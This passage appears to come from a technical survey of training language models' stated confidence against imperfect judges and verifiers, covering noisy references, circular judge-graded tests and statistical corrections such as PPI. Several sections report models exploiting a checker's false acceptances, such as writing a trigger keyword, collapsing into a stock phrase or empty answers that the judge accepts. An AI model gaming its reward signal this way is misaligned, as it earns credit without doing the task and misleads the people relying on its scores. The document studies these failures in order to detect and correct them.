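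Errors that match the model's own mistakes do more damage. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced some or all of the reference answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training problems with the model's own wrong answers. About 16% of the "wrong" references in earlier work, which had reported little harm from such training, were actually right. After Zhu and Kang removed these, average test accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with clean data when 10% of the references were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were.

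The checking software worked in this experiment, and only the references were faulty. But the rewards were the same as a judge would give if it shared the model's mistakes and accepted nothing else. For such a judge, m is 1 for the model's usual wrong answer and 0 for the correct one. The model earned about two and a half times as much reward as on clean data, because it already tended to give these wrong answers. Its entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over possible next words, was 9% lower. Zhu and Kang describe this as a "confirmation bias loop", in which the model is rewarded for what it already favours and stops exploring alternatives. The drop in entropy is some evidence that the model became more certain while learning from wrong labels, though entropy isn't the same as stated confidence.

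### Errors that the model learns to trigger

The worst outcomes come from false acceptances that a model can trigger by writing in a certain way. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied these in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using sums of long decimal numbers, where they always knew the right answer. They built specific errors into an otherwise perfect checker and used it to train two small models. With the perfect checker, training raised the models' accuracy from about 20% to about 90%.

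In one version, the checker accepted any answer close enough to the correct number. By about step 50 of 500, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave, and accuracy levelled off. The formula predicts this, because once m is 1 for a rough answer, that answer already has the maximum expected reward and a more careful one can't earn more.

In another version, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular keyword. Accuracy depended on the kind of writing associated with that word. When the keyword was a polite opening word, the model still worked through the sum, and Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64%. When it was a word associated with computer code, the model wrote code-like text with made-up results, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. If nearly all of these answers contained the keyword, a model trained with RLCR would have stated close to 100% confidence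 in both cases.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the pattern appears before training and whether answers containing it are better or worse than average. Common patterns that go with bad answers lead to collapse, while rare ones tend to disappear. The checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to how training turns out. Models did worse when the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number than when it accepted them on both sides, even though the one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first.

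False rejections were much less harmful because the models could learn to avoid them. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy recovered. This suggests that training the answers pushes a judge's errors in one direction. The model moves away from styles that the judge wrongly rejects and towards those that it wrongly accepts, so a confidence that starts out too low could end up too high. (If the judge rejects every answer in some subject, the model can't avoid the error and learns nothing there.)

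These errors were artificial, but similar failures have occurred with real judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of a model's outputs turned into the same stock opening phrase, which the judge accepted. With another judge, five of ten runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Models don't always exploit a judge's weaknesses, however. When researchers planted eight biases in judges, models exploited six, after 68 to 478 training steps, but never the other two. A short run may therefore end before the model begins to exploit its judge.

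Some false acceptances raise the reward without changing the answers much. In a programming experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, incomplete unit tests increased the training reward by about 8 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. Accuracy alone would not reveal the problem, but confidence trained on those tests would be about 8 points too high.

### How accurate does the judge need to be?

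Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, tested judges on 2,000 answers that people had labelled, half of them correct. The judges could see reference answers. Yan and colleagues then used four of these judges to train the same 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The last column follows Gupta and Joshi's summary of the results:

| Judge | Accuracy on the labelled answers | 1 − a − r | Trained model compared with its starting point |
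|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61% | 0.22 | worse |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81% | 0.62 | worse |
| Qwen3-4B | 92% | 0.84 | better |
| gpt-oss-20b | 95% | 0.90 | better |

The results don't establish 81% and 92% as thresholds, because no judge fell between them and only one model was trained. The third column is more informative, and can be calculated from the accuracies because half the answers were correct. If the errors had been random, even the two weaker judges should have produced slow improvement, because 1 − a − r was above zero. The decline suggests that their errors favoured particular wrong answers, or that the judges did worse on the trained model's answers than on the labelled ones.

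Other results also show that a judge's measured accuracy is only a rough guide to how well it trains a model. Gupta and Joshi mention a verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points more. They also mention a checklist-based judge that did worse than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better models.

A judge's error rates can also change when the answers change. In *Variation in Verification*, Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics answers without reference answers. It accepted 32% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. This comparison is between different models, so it doesn't prove that the judge would also accept more wrong answers as a single model improves during training, but it makes this plausible.

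Suppose a model's accuracy rises from 50% to 80% during training while its judge's false acceptance rate rises from 0.32 to 0.83, and the judge accepts every correct answer. The model's average confidence would rise from 66% to about 97%. It would be right much more often but still overconfident by roughly 16 points. Its confidence would also be less useful, because an answer it could identify as wrong would get 83% instead of 32%.

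Medical answers graded against lists of criteria provide some direct evidence of such a change during training. Gupta and Joshi report that with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. They found no such trend with a strong judge.

### When the model grades itself

In the extreme case, the same model produces both the answers and the verdicts, and both change during training. A common method is majority voting, in which the model answers each question many times and training rewards each answer that matches the most common one.

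Suppose that in 60% of its samples a model says cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and in the other 40% it says cracking them does nothing. In a vote of 65 samples, "arthritis" wins about 95% of the time, so m is about 0.95 for that answer and 0.05 for the other, whatever the medical facts are. Under RLCR, the expected reward would be about 0.90 for the arthritis answer and almost zero for the other, so training would make the model give the arthritis answer more often and the next vote would be even more one-sided.

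*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) shows mathematically that training a model on rewards derived from its own outputs sharpens the preferences it started with. This helps if the model was mostly confident about the right answers and hurts otherwise. In the paper's experiments, performance rose and then fell under every such method.

In one majority-voting experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were scattered, so most of them didn't match the majority even when the majority was wrong. The rewards become less accurate as training makes the answers more alike. In one of He and colleagues' runs, according to Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the measured reward kept rising.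 In another study, accuracy fell from 44% to 2.4% as the reward rose.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. The paper attributes collapse to links between problems, since an update that makes the model more certain on one problem also affects its answers to others. In the most extreme cases, the model gives the same answer to every problem. The majority answer then always matches the model's own, so a model that stated 100% confidence would have no Brier penalty.

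Freezing the grader, as LoVeC does, stops it from changing along with the model, but that isn't always safer. Gupta and Joshi mention an experiment that rewarded the model's own certainty. The model exploited a frozen copy of itself near step 100, while a version updated with the model went unexploited for 150 steps. Access to search results should make LoVeC's grader harder to exploit.

### Is an imperfect verifier good enough?

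Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) argue for tolerating verifier errors in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs and scored the programs with unit tests. To simulate a faulty verifier, they sometimes reversed the test results for all 16 programs the model had written for a problem. With up to 20% of these groups reversed, the average score late in training was within 1 point of the 0.890 reached with correct results. With 30% reversed, it was about 2 points lower. The experiments had few runs, and at 20% the data are consistent with a loss of nearly 3 points.

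Reversing a whole group flips every comparison in it, so the best program looks like the worst. But if this happens to 30% of groups, the other 70% still push the model in the right direction. Plesner and colleagues also drew new errors each time a problem came up, so the model had no persistent mistake to learn. They say this doesn't represent a verifier with lasting blind spots.

Their runs with real model judges were less reassuring. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for correct test results. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave rose. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results, but a larger share of the results the smaller judge accepted were wrong. Each judge had only one run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

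These results don't contradict those of Zhu and Kang, because the errors were of different kinds. What matters for accuracy is which answer the judge is most likely to accept:

| Kind of error | Answer with the highest m | Accuracy in experiments | Confidence to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | the one most likely to be correct | slower learning, sometimes a lower final level | pulled towards the middle of the scale |
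| Shared with the model | its usual mistake, on the affected questions | steady loss as errors increase | too high on those mistakes |
| False acceptances the model can trigger | any answer with the trigger | plateau or collapse | close to 100% on almost everything |

The last column is inferred from the formula for m. It shows that a verifier can be good enough for training answers and still be bad for training confidence. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, the best versions of the model wrote fully correct programs about 81% of the time, with either 30% or none of the groups reversed. But if 30% of pass-or-fail labels were reversed at random, m would be 0.3 + 0.4p. The model's confidence would then average about 62% and never exceed 70%, even for a program that was certain to work.

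Accuracy can improve even when the rewards contain no information. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model had already seen many of the test problems. Consistent with this, the gain mostly disappeared on a newer test. If the random reward were a coin flip, RLCR would teach the model to state 50% confidence in every answer, however much its accuracy improved.

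Fixing accuracy doesn't necessarily fix confidence either. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with the perfect one at every tenth training step. Where accuracy had levelled off, it mostly recovered. But in most cases the models kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning, so the faulty checker accepted every answer. With RLCR, nine tenths of the labels would then be "correct" regardless of the answer, and the confidence that scores best would be 0.9 + 0.1p, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. That is 90% even for an answer that is certain to be wrong.

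## Can a test graded by the same judge reveal the problem?

A model that predicts its judge's verdicts perfectly will pass any calibration test that the same judge grades. For example, the judge will accept 72% of the answers that the model gives 72% confidence, so the measured calibration error will be zero whether or not the answers are correct.

Take the earlier judge that favours fluent answers. The model trained on it states 72% for fluent answers, of which 40% are correct, and 58% for plain ones, of which 60% are correct. Suppose a second model gives the same answers, half in each style, but states the true probabilities:

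| Model | Calibration error, judge's labels | Calibration error, correct labels | AUROC, judge's labels | AUROC, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the judge | 0 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| States the true probabilities | 0.17 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

A developer with only the judge's labels would choose the first model, even though its confidence ranks answers worse than chance. A larger test wouldn't help, because more verdicts only give a more precise estimate of how often the judge marks an answer correct.

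### Circular tests in practice

In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained small models to predict how GPT-5.4 would score their answers for helpfulness, correctness and three other qualities. GPT-5.4 supplied the training scores and also graded the main test. They define calibration as agreement between the predicted scores and GPT-5.4's scores, where 1 is perfect, so it is not directly tied to the share of correct answers. For Qwen3-4B, training raised this agreement by an average of 0.085 over four test sets.

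Two other models then scored the same outputs. The average gain was 0.106 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.071 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so Qwen had not merely learned GPT-5.4's peculiarities. But a bias shared by all three judges could raise all three figures, and no people graded the answers. The paper acknowledges that its results may inherit the judges' biases.

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) compares a model judge's labels with human labels in search, though it doesn't involve confidence training. Clarke and Dietz reordered the results of systems entered in a search competition using ratings from UMBRELA, a language-model judge that rates how relevant a passage is to a query. When the same ratings served as the test labels, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, but those twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with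 human labels.

The reordering did improve the results by human standards, so the gain was partly real. But comparisons between systems became less reliable. Among the top 60 systems, UMBRELA's ratings and human ratings disagreed about which of two systems was better for 8% of pairs before the reordering and 18% after it. Among the top five, they disagreed on seven of the ten pairs. People had judged only 27 queries, so the exact figures are uncertain. This is close to a worst case, because the systems used the judge's ratings directly, whereas a trained model only approximates its judge. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) advises against grading a system with a judge that may be part of it, or with a closely related judge.

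### Which errors distort a comparison

A judge can distort a test even if it had no part in training. Santilli and colleagues work out what a grader's errors do to AUROC. Let u be the share of accepted answers that are correct, w the share of rejected answers that are wrong, and A the AUROC with correct labels. If the grader's errors are unrelated to the confidence once one knows whether an answer is correct, their result simplifies to

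measured AUROC = 0.5 + (u + w − 1)(A − 0.5)

With u = 0.9 and w = 0.8, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.71, and a true AUROC of 0.70 is measured as 0.64. The distance from chance shrinks by the same factor in both cases, so the better method still scores higher if u + w is above 1 and the sample is large enough.

Correlated errors can change the order. If the grader tends to wrongly accept answers that carry high confidence, the measured AUROC is too high. If it tends to wrongly accept doubtful ones, the measured AUROC is too low. Both effects appear in the earlier example of 200 answers, half given with 90% confidence (60 correct) and half with 40% (40 correct), where the judge accepts every correct answer and 30 wrong ones:

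| Wrong answers the judge accepts | Measured calibration error | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 12 of 40 confident ones, 18 of 60 doubtful ones | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| 28 of 40 confident ones, 2 of 60 doubtful ones | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| 2 of 40 confident ones, 28 of 60 doubtful ones | 0.28 | 0.47 |

In the third row, an overconfident model looks almost perfectly calibrated because its mistakes happen to coincide with the judge's, although it has learned nothing from the judge. The errors in the second row are of the harmless kind, but they still change the calibration error. The reassuring half of the result therefore applies to AUROC but not to calibration or the Brier score, where even one-sided random errors favour whichever model is biased in the same direction.

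The judge's errors can change the measured calibration error by at most the judge's error rate, however those errors are distributed. If it mislabels 3% of the test answers, the change is at most 0.03. A judge-graded test is therefore informative when the judge is known to be very accurate on the answers being tested, as it may be for short answers with good references.

### Length as a shared influence

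Santilli and colleagues looked for correlated errors in practice by testing eight measures of uncertainty with seven graders, on four models' answers to questions from four datasets. They found that answer length affected both the uncertainty measures and the graders' verdicts. One common measure of confidence multiplies the probabilities of every piece of text in an answer. Each probability is below 1, so longer answers tend to count as less certain.

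Some graders also penalise length. ROUGE-L compares the sequence of words in an answer with the reference, and its F1 version marks an answer down for extra words. Against the reference "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1, but "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.29 and fails the common cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5. This makes any uncertainty measure that rises with answer length look good. Santilli and colleagues tested length alone as a measure of uncertainty. It did about as well as the other methods when the grader compared words or numerical representations of meaning, but came last when a language model was the judge.

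*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports a similar effect. On Mistral-7B's answers to Google search questions, a measure based on the average probability of each piece of text had an AUROC of 0.852 when ROUGE-L graded the answers and 0.584 when GPT-4o-mini did. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, but that is relative to the lower figure; relative to the original figure, the drop is 31%. On Llama's answers to trivia questions, switching from ROUGE-L to GPT-4o-mini raised the AUROC from 0.733 to 0.789.

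These results favour model judges, which were the least affected by length and the closest to human labels in Santilli and colleagues' tests. Replacing a word-matching grader with a model judge will usually make the test more accurate if the method being tested was not trained on a judge's verdicts.

The human check is limited, though, because the four people who labelled each of the 450 answers were told to compare it with the reference and not to use their own knowledge. The check shows that judges can recognise an answer that matches the reference, but not that they can recognise a true answer without one. Judges can also have a length bias. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), which tested whether detectors could spot unsupported text, found a weak correlation of 0.17 between a judge's errors and length, accounting for about 3% of the variation in those errors.

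Length is just one possible influence. Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary or writing style might also affect both a model's stated confidence and a judge's verdict, though they didn't test this. They warn against using one model as both grader and source of confidence. That warning applies even more to trained confidence, because training on a judge's verdicts rewards the model for finding every feature the judge reacts to, while two separate models may or may not react to the same features. Some probes in the study were trained on verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B, which was also one of the graders. How well the probes did relative to other methods varied widely between graders, but the paper doesn't isolate how much of that variation came from training and testing with the same judge.

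### A judge tested on its own labels

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) directly measured the effect of a related judge. Their dataset, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers to questions about accompanying articles, and people labelled each sentence by whether the article supported it. A commercial language model also labelled the answers, and 74.9% of its labels matched the human ones. The researchers then scored several detectors of unsupported answers against each set of labels, using F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged answers that are unsupported and the share of unsupported answers that are flagged.

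| Detector | F1, judge's labels | F1, human labels | Accuracy, judge's labels | Accuracy, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's prompt plus three examples | 0.929 | 0.692 | 93.0% | 73.8% |
| The same prompt, rewritten by a tool | 0.912 | 0.670 | 91.3% | 71.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT (compares several sampled answers) | 0.763 | 0.675 | 74.7% | 75.7% |
| Mistral-7B fine-tuned on human labels | 0.708 | 0.663 | 68.5% | 72.7% |

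By human labels, the four detectors are about equally good. By the judge's labels, the two that use versions of its own prompt appear far better than the others. F1 rises for all four, partly because the judge flags 37% more answers than people do, but accuracy rises only for the judge's two relatives. (The accuracies in the last two rows are rougher, because the researchers chose those detectors' cut-offs to maximise F1 on the test labels.)

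The first detector follows the judge closely, disagreeing with it on only 7.0% of answers, although each is wrong on about a quarter of them. The detector must therefore repeat about 88% of the judge's errors, compared with 26% if their errors were independent. The paper also gives the noise in every set of flawed labels as 15%, which conflicts with its figure of 74.9% for the judge's accuracy. The 15% figure can't be right for the judge's labels, because the detector is wrong on 26.2% of answers and differs from the judge on 7.0%, so the judge must be wrong on at least 19.2%.

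Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of flawed training labels by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on the judge's labels instead of human ones. Its F1 against human labels fell from 0.663 to 0.643, and its accuracy from 72.7% to 70.1%, a small loss given that a quarter of the judge's labels were wrong. In their summary, they write that answer-dependent errors do significant harm, unlike random ones, but in their results section they report no significant difference between the two. The numbers support the results section, since randomly flipped labels gave an F1 of 0.631.

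This is weak evidence about calibration. The detectors rated other models' answers, and F1 depends only on which side of the cut-off each score falls. With a cut-off of 50%, a detector could give every answer it flags a score of 51% or 99% and get the same F1. The researchers also chose the fine-tuned model's cut-off using the human test labels. If training on the judge's labels had made all its scores too high, a higher cut-off would have kept F1 from revealing the problem. The paper doesn't report how a detector trained on the judge's labels scores when tested against that judge's labels, which would have shown how much is concealed when the same judge grades both training and testing.

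### Several judges

A developer who can choose the grader can make a method look better by that choice alone. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, compared 14 measures of uncertainty and counted how often each ranked in the top three. The measure based on average probability ranked there in 12.5% of cases when the grader was the average of several model judges, and in 44.4% when they picked whichever grader gave it the best results. For answer length, the share rose from 31% to 56%.

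One recommendation is to calculate the AUROC separately with several judges and prompts, then average the results. With one judge, the standard deviation of the result could reach 0.04, about as large as the differences between many methods. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further.

This is a good reason not to rely on one judge's verdicts, but it doesn't show that four judges remove half of the bias. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimated the spread by drawing repeatedly at random from 14 sets of results. The average of four such draws always has half the spread of one, whatever mistakes the judges share. Averaging makes the result depend less on which judge the developer picked, but it doesn't remove the errors that judges have in common. Those may be most of the errors, since nine judges in an earlier experiment were worth only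 about two independent votes. If the panel includes the training judge or models related to it, the average will also still be biased towards the trained model.

Ielanskyi and colleagues also propose tasks that need no judge because a program can check the answer exactly, such as writing code or writing text that meets stated constraints. On the constrained texts, a valid answer could look nothing like the reference, so only the largest judges with an adapted prompt ranked the uncertainty measures in a similar order to the exact check. But good calibration on code wouldn't show whether training on a judge's verdicts had made the model overconfident about medicine.

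### Scoring the same confidences twice

The direct way to expose the fault is to score the same answers and confidences twice, once against the judge's labels and once against careful human labels. Feng and colleagues did this with exact match in place of the judge, and the two sets of labels favoured different rules. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows the same pattern with human graders labelling photographs. Adjusting a classifier's confidence to fit the annotators' votes lowered the calibration error measured against those votes but raised it against the reference labels.

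*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) scores one set of stated confidences against four targets, including a second run of the same model and the majority of human annotators. It recommends naming the target next to every calibration figure. A reader could then tell "0.04 against GPT-4o's verdicts" from "0.04 against human labels".

The comparison should include the direction of the error as well as its size. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) trained a classifier on labels with errors added. With clean labels, its calibration error was 0.070 and it was overconfident by 6.6 points. When 10% of the labels were wrong, the calibration error was almost the same, at 0.064, but the classifier was underconfident by 4.6 points. Only one run used those labels, but it shows that calibration error can stay about the same when a classifier goes from overconfident to underconfident.

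Even a comparison with human labels can miss the problem if it pools all the answers. Suppose a judge is lenient about medicine and strict about history:

| Topic | Average confidence | Judge accepts | People accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65% | 65% | 50% |
| History | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Both together | 65% | 65% | 65% |

If the model states 65% for every answer, its overall calibration error is zero with either set of labels. Only the separate rows show that users should trust its medical answers less and its historical ones more. The overall error can also hide differences between styles, so a developer should compare long answers with short ones and assertive answers with hedged ones, preferably within a topic.

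If the model's confidence in a group matches the judge's acceptance rate but not the human one, the model has probably learned the judge's error. If it matches neither, there may be another cause, such as training that stopped too early. With 100 answers in a group, the share that people accept is accurate to within about 10 percentage points. Four topics with two styles each make eight groups, which would need 800 labelled answers, or about 36 hours of work at the pace of Feng and colleagues' two annotators. The developer should choose the groups in advance, because among twenty groups one is likely to show a gap of about 10 points by chance.

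Labels from an earlier model are a poor substitute for labels from the current one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction for a judge's errors may not work equally well for two models being compared. The risk is greater when training has changed the answers.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows how to correct for mistakes in human labels when the annotators' error rates are known, but the correction assumes that, given the true answer, the annotators' errors are independent of the judge's. Popular myths break that assumption. If the annotators believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, and the judge also marks that claim correct, comparing their labels will show no gap. Annotators therefore need reliable sources to check against, especially for answers that the judge and the model both favour.

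## What keeps a judge's errors out of the learned confidence?

Human labels can reveal that a model has learned its judge's errors, and can sometimes help remove them. A developer can correct the judge's labels before training, adjust the model's confidence after training, or give the judge better information and let it express doubt. LoVeC used the last approach, with graders that read evidence and rated each sentence from 0 to 10 instead of answering yes or no. But Zhang and colleagues didn't train a version without these features, so it's unclear how much they helped. The evidence for the other remedies comes from evaluating models or adjusting the probabilities of classifiers and judges, not from training a language model's confidence.

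### Undoing known error rates

If a judge's error rates are constant, a fully trained model states m = a + (1 − a − r)p. A developer who knows the rates can solve for the probability that the answer is correct:

p = (m − a) / (1 − a − r)

With a = 0.2 and r = 0.1, a stated confidence of 41% becomes 0.21/0.7 = 30%.

The correction can also be applied to the labels. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* replaces each verdict v, which is 1 or 0, with (v − a)/(1 − a − r). For the same judge, "correct" becomes 1.14 and "wrong" becomes −0.29. If the judge accepts 41% of the answers that look alike to the model, these new labels average 0.30, so a model trained on them with the Brier score would learn to state 30%. With a label of 1.14, the logarithmic reward grows without limit as the confidence approaches 100%, so the paper keeps confidences away from 0% and 100%.

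*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) applies the same idea to medical image classifiers, using an estimate of how often each true label is recorded as a different one. The findings also suggest that wrong labels disrupt calibration more than they disrupt the classifier's training.

The correction's weak point is the estimate of the judge's error rates. An error in a shifts the corrected confidence by roughly that error times (1 − p)/(1 − a − r), so it matters most for answers with low p and judges with high error rates. The table shows an answer with p = 0.3 under two judges, the second of which is the typical judge of feedback on student code.

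| Judge | Confidence learned | Corrected, a set 5 points too low | Corrected, a exact | Corrected, a set 5 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.20, r = 0.10 | 41% | 35% | 30% | 25% |
| a = 0.75, r = 0.04 | 81% | 43% | 30% | 8% |

Measuring the second judge's false acceptance rate to within 5 percentage points requires about 290 wrong answers. Only 7.5% of the feedback in that study was invalid, so people would have to check nearly 4,000 pieces of feedback to find 290 invalid ones. The correction also magnifies any error in the trained confidence, by a factor of 1.4 for the first judge and almost 5 for the second.

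### Correcting an average

Researchers have mostly used this correction for a model's overall accuracy. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* adapts it to model judges and adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates. It also recommends labelling a few answers of each kind first, then using the remaining labels to estimate whichever error rate contributes more uncertainty.

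Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same data but doesn't estimate error rates. It takes the share of answers the judge accepts in a large set and subtracts the judge's average error on a small human-labelled sample. If the judge accepts 50% of 10,000 answers, and in the sample it accepts 51% while people accept 35%, the estimate is 50% − 16% = 34%. A refined version, PPI++, also adjusts the weight given to the judge's verdicts, so a poor judge has little influence.

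Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI gives more precise estimates than the error-rate correction in large samples. Their formulas show how large the difference can be. Suppose a model is right on a third of its answers, and the judge has a = 0.3 and r = 0.1. People label 200 randomly chosen answers, and the judge grades as many as the developer likes:

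| Method | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.5 points |
| Error-rate correction | ±9.5 points |
| PPI | ±6.3 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.4 points |

With this judge, the error-rate correction is less precise than ignoring the judge altogether. It would do much better with an accurate judge.

Correcting for the judge's measured error rates doesn't require labelled answers that resemble the ones being tested, as long as the judge's error rates are the same for both. PPI, by contrast, needs a labelled sample of the answers being tested. It is therefore tempting to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for every new model.

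*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows what can go wrong. It compares two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
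| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Correcting the verdicts with the same error rates for both models made the comparison worse than leaving them uncorrected, and the intervals excluded zero, so the wrong conclusion looked certain. The judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the judge, 1 − a − r was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but one interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ gave the right direction but overstated the lead by about nine or ten points.

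Checking whether the error rates match is necessary but may not be enough. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the judges were not clearly better at grading one than the other. The correction with shared error rates still put Gemma 5.7 to 8.9 points behind the other model.

PPI could in principle also be used in training. A developer would compute the average Brier penalty with the judge's labels, then subtract the average amount by which that penalty exceeds the penalty under human labels on the sample that has both. On average, the result equals the penalty under human labels, even if the judge's errors depend on the answer. But Chen and colleagues study only averages such as accuracy and win rates. The subtracted term would also be noisy with few human labels.

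### A blind spot in one topic

None of these corrections works well for errors confined to a single topic. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers overall but 60% of wrong answers about joints, and rejects 10% of correct answers everywhere. The model then learns to state 69% for an answer about joints with p = 0.3. Correcting this with the overall rates gives (0.69 − 0.2)/0.7 = 70%, which is slightly worse. Using the rates for joints instead gives the correct 30%.

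*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* includes a version of its accuracy correction that lets the judge's performance vary between groups of answers. But someone still has to suspect that answers about joints need their own group and collect labels for it. A random sample is unlikely to reveal a narrow error. If the judge marks a particular myth as correct in one answer in a thousand, a sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of containing any such answer.

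In the extreme case, the judge accepts every claim about knuckle-cracking, true or false. Then a = 1 and r = 0, so the formula divides by zero. The verdicts carry no information about which claims are true, so the developer needs another source of labels.

### Recalibrating on a few good labels

A developer can also keep the judge's labels unchanged and adjust the trained confidence with a calibration map, such as a Platt map, fitted to a small human-labelled sample. This method needs no model of the judge's errors, but it assumes that answers with the same stated confidence need the same adjustment, both in the sample and in later use.

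That assumption fails for the judge that favours fluent answers. Its student states 72% confidence in fluent answers, but only 40% of them are correct. It states 58% for plain answers, and 60% of those are correct. A map that never decreases can't give the plain answers higher confidence than the fluent ones. If the two kinds are equally common, the best it can do is assign 50% to both, which is perfectly calibrated but no longer distinguishes them. Fitting a separate map for each style would solve the problem, provided the developer knew that style mattered.

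*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* tests whether such maps survive a change of task. It adjusts a judge's own stated probability that an answer is correct, which is the number a developer might use as a soft label. Across 13 judges, eight kinds of task and answers from two models, it covers 1,176 transfers from one task to another. The main results come from eight small judges and 448 transfers:

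| Map fitted on | Type of map | Average change in Brier score | Share of cases made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other task | Platt | −0.052 | 34% |
| One other task | temperature scaling | −0.147 | 13% |
| The seven other tasks together | temperature scaling | −0.163 | 17% |
| 16 answers from the task itself | Platt | −0.136 | 12% |
| 16 answers from the task itself | temperature scaling | −0.171 | 9% |

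Labels from the right task helped with both types of map. The gap between 34% and 9% is partly due to the switch from Platt to temperature scaling, which fits only one number and so is less likely to overfit when there are so few labels. For temperature scaling alone, the improvement was from 13% to 9%.

The judges' raw probabilities were also very poor to begin with, with an average Brier score of 0.414. The best method lowered this to about 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 earned by stating 50% for every answer. The maps therefore mostly removed false certainty, without making the judges much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the raw score was 0.232. Platt maps from other tasks worsened it by 0.052 on average, while maps fitted to 16 answers from the right task improved it by the same amount and never worsened it. This suggests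 that a map borrowed from another task can do more damage when the judge is better, though the evidence comes from only one judge.

The labels in this audit came mostly from fixed rules and unit tests rather than people, and each test had only 24 answers. A better Brier score didn't always lead to better decisions. When the eight judges accepted answers above 50% confidence, a Platt map fitted on other tasks reduced the share of answers they accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the average decision loss from 0.51 to 0.73.

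A short argument in the paper shows that calibrating confidence on a new task requires either labels from that task or an assumption about it. Two tasks could have questions, answers and judge's scores that look identical, even though 25% of the answers are correct in one and 75% in the other. A method without labels would give the same confidence for both, so it would be off by at least 25 percentage points on one of them.

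### Several unreliable labels

Sometimes a developer has no trustworthy labels, only verdicts from several unreliable graders on each answer. If the graders err independently, the developer can work out how reliable each one is from their pattern of agreement. Three graders can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose shares add up to 1, so they provide seven independent figures. There are also seven unknowns: the share of answers that are correct, and a false acceptance rate and a false rejection rate for each grader. If a particular grader is known to be better than chance, the seven figures determine all seven unknowns. Two graders are enough if the developer can split the answers by stated confidence into two groups with different shares of correct answers.

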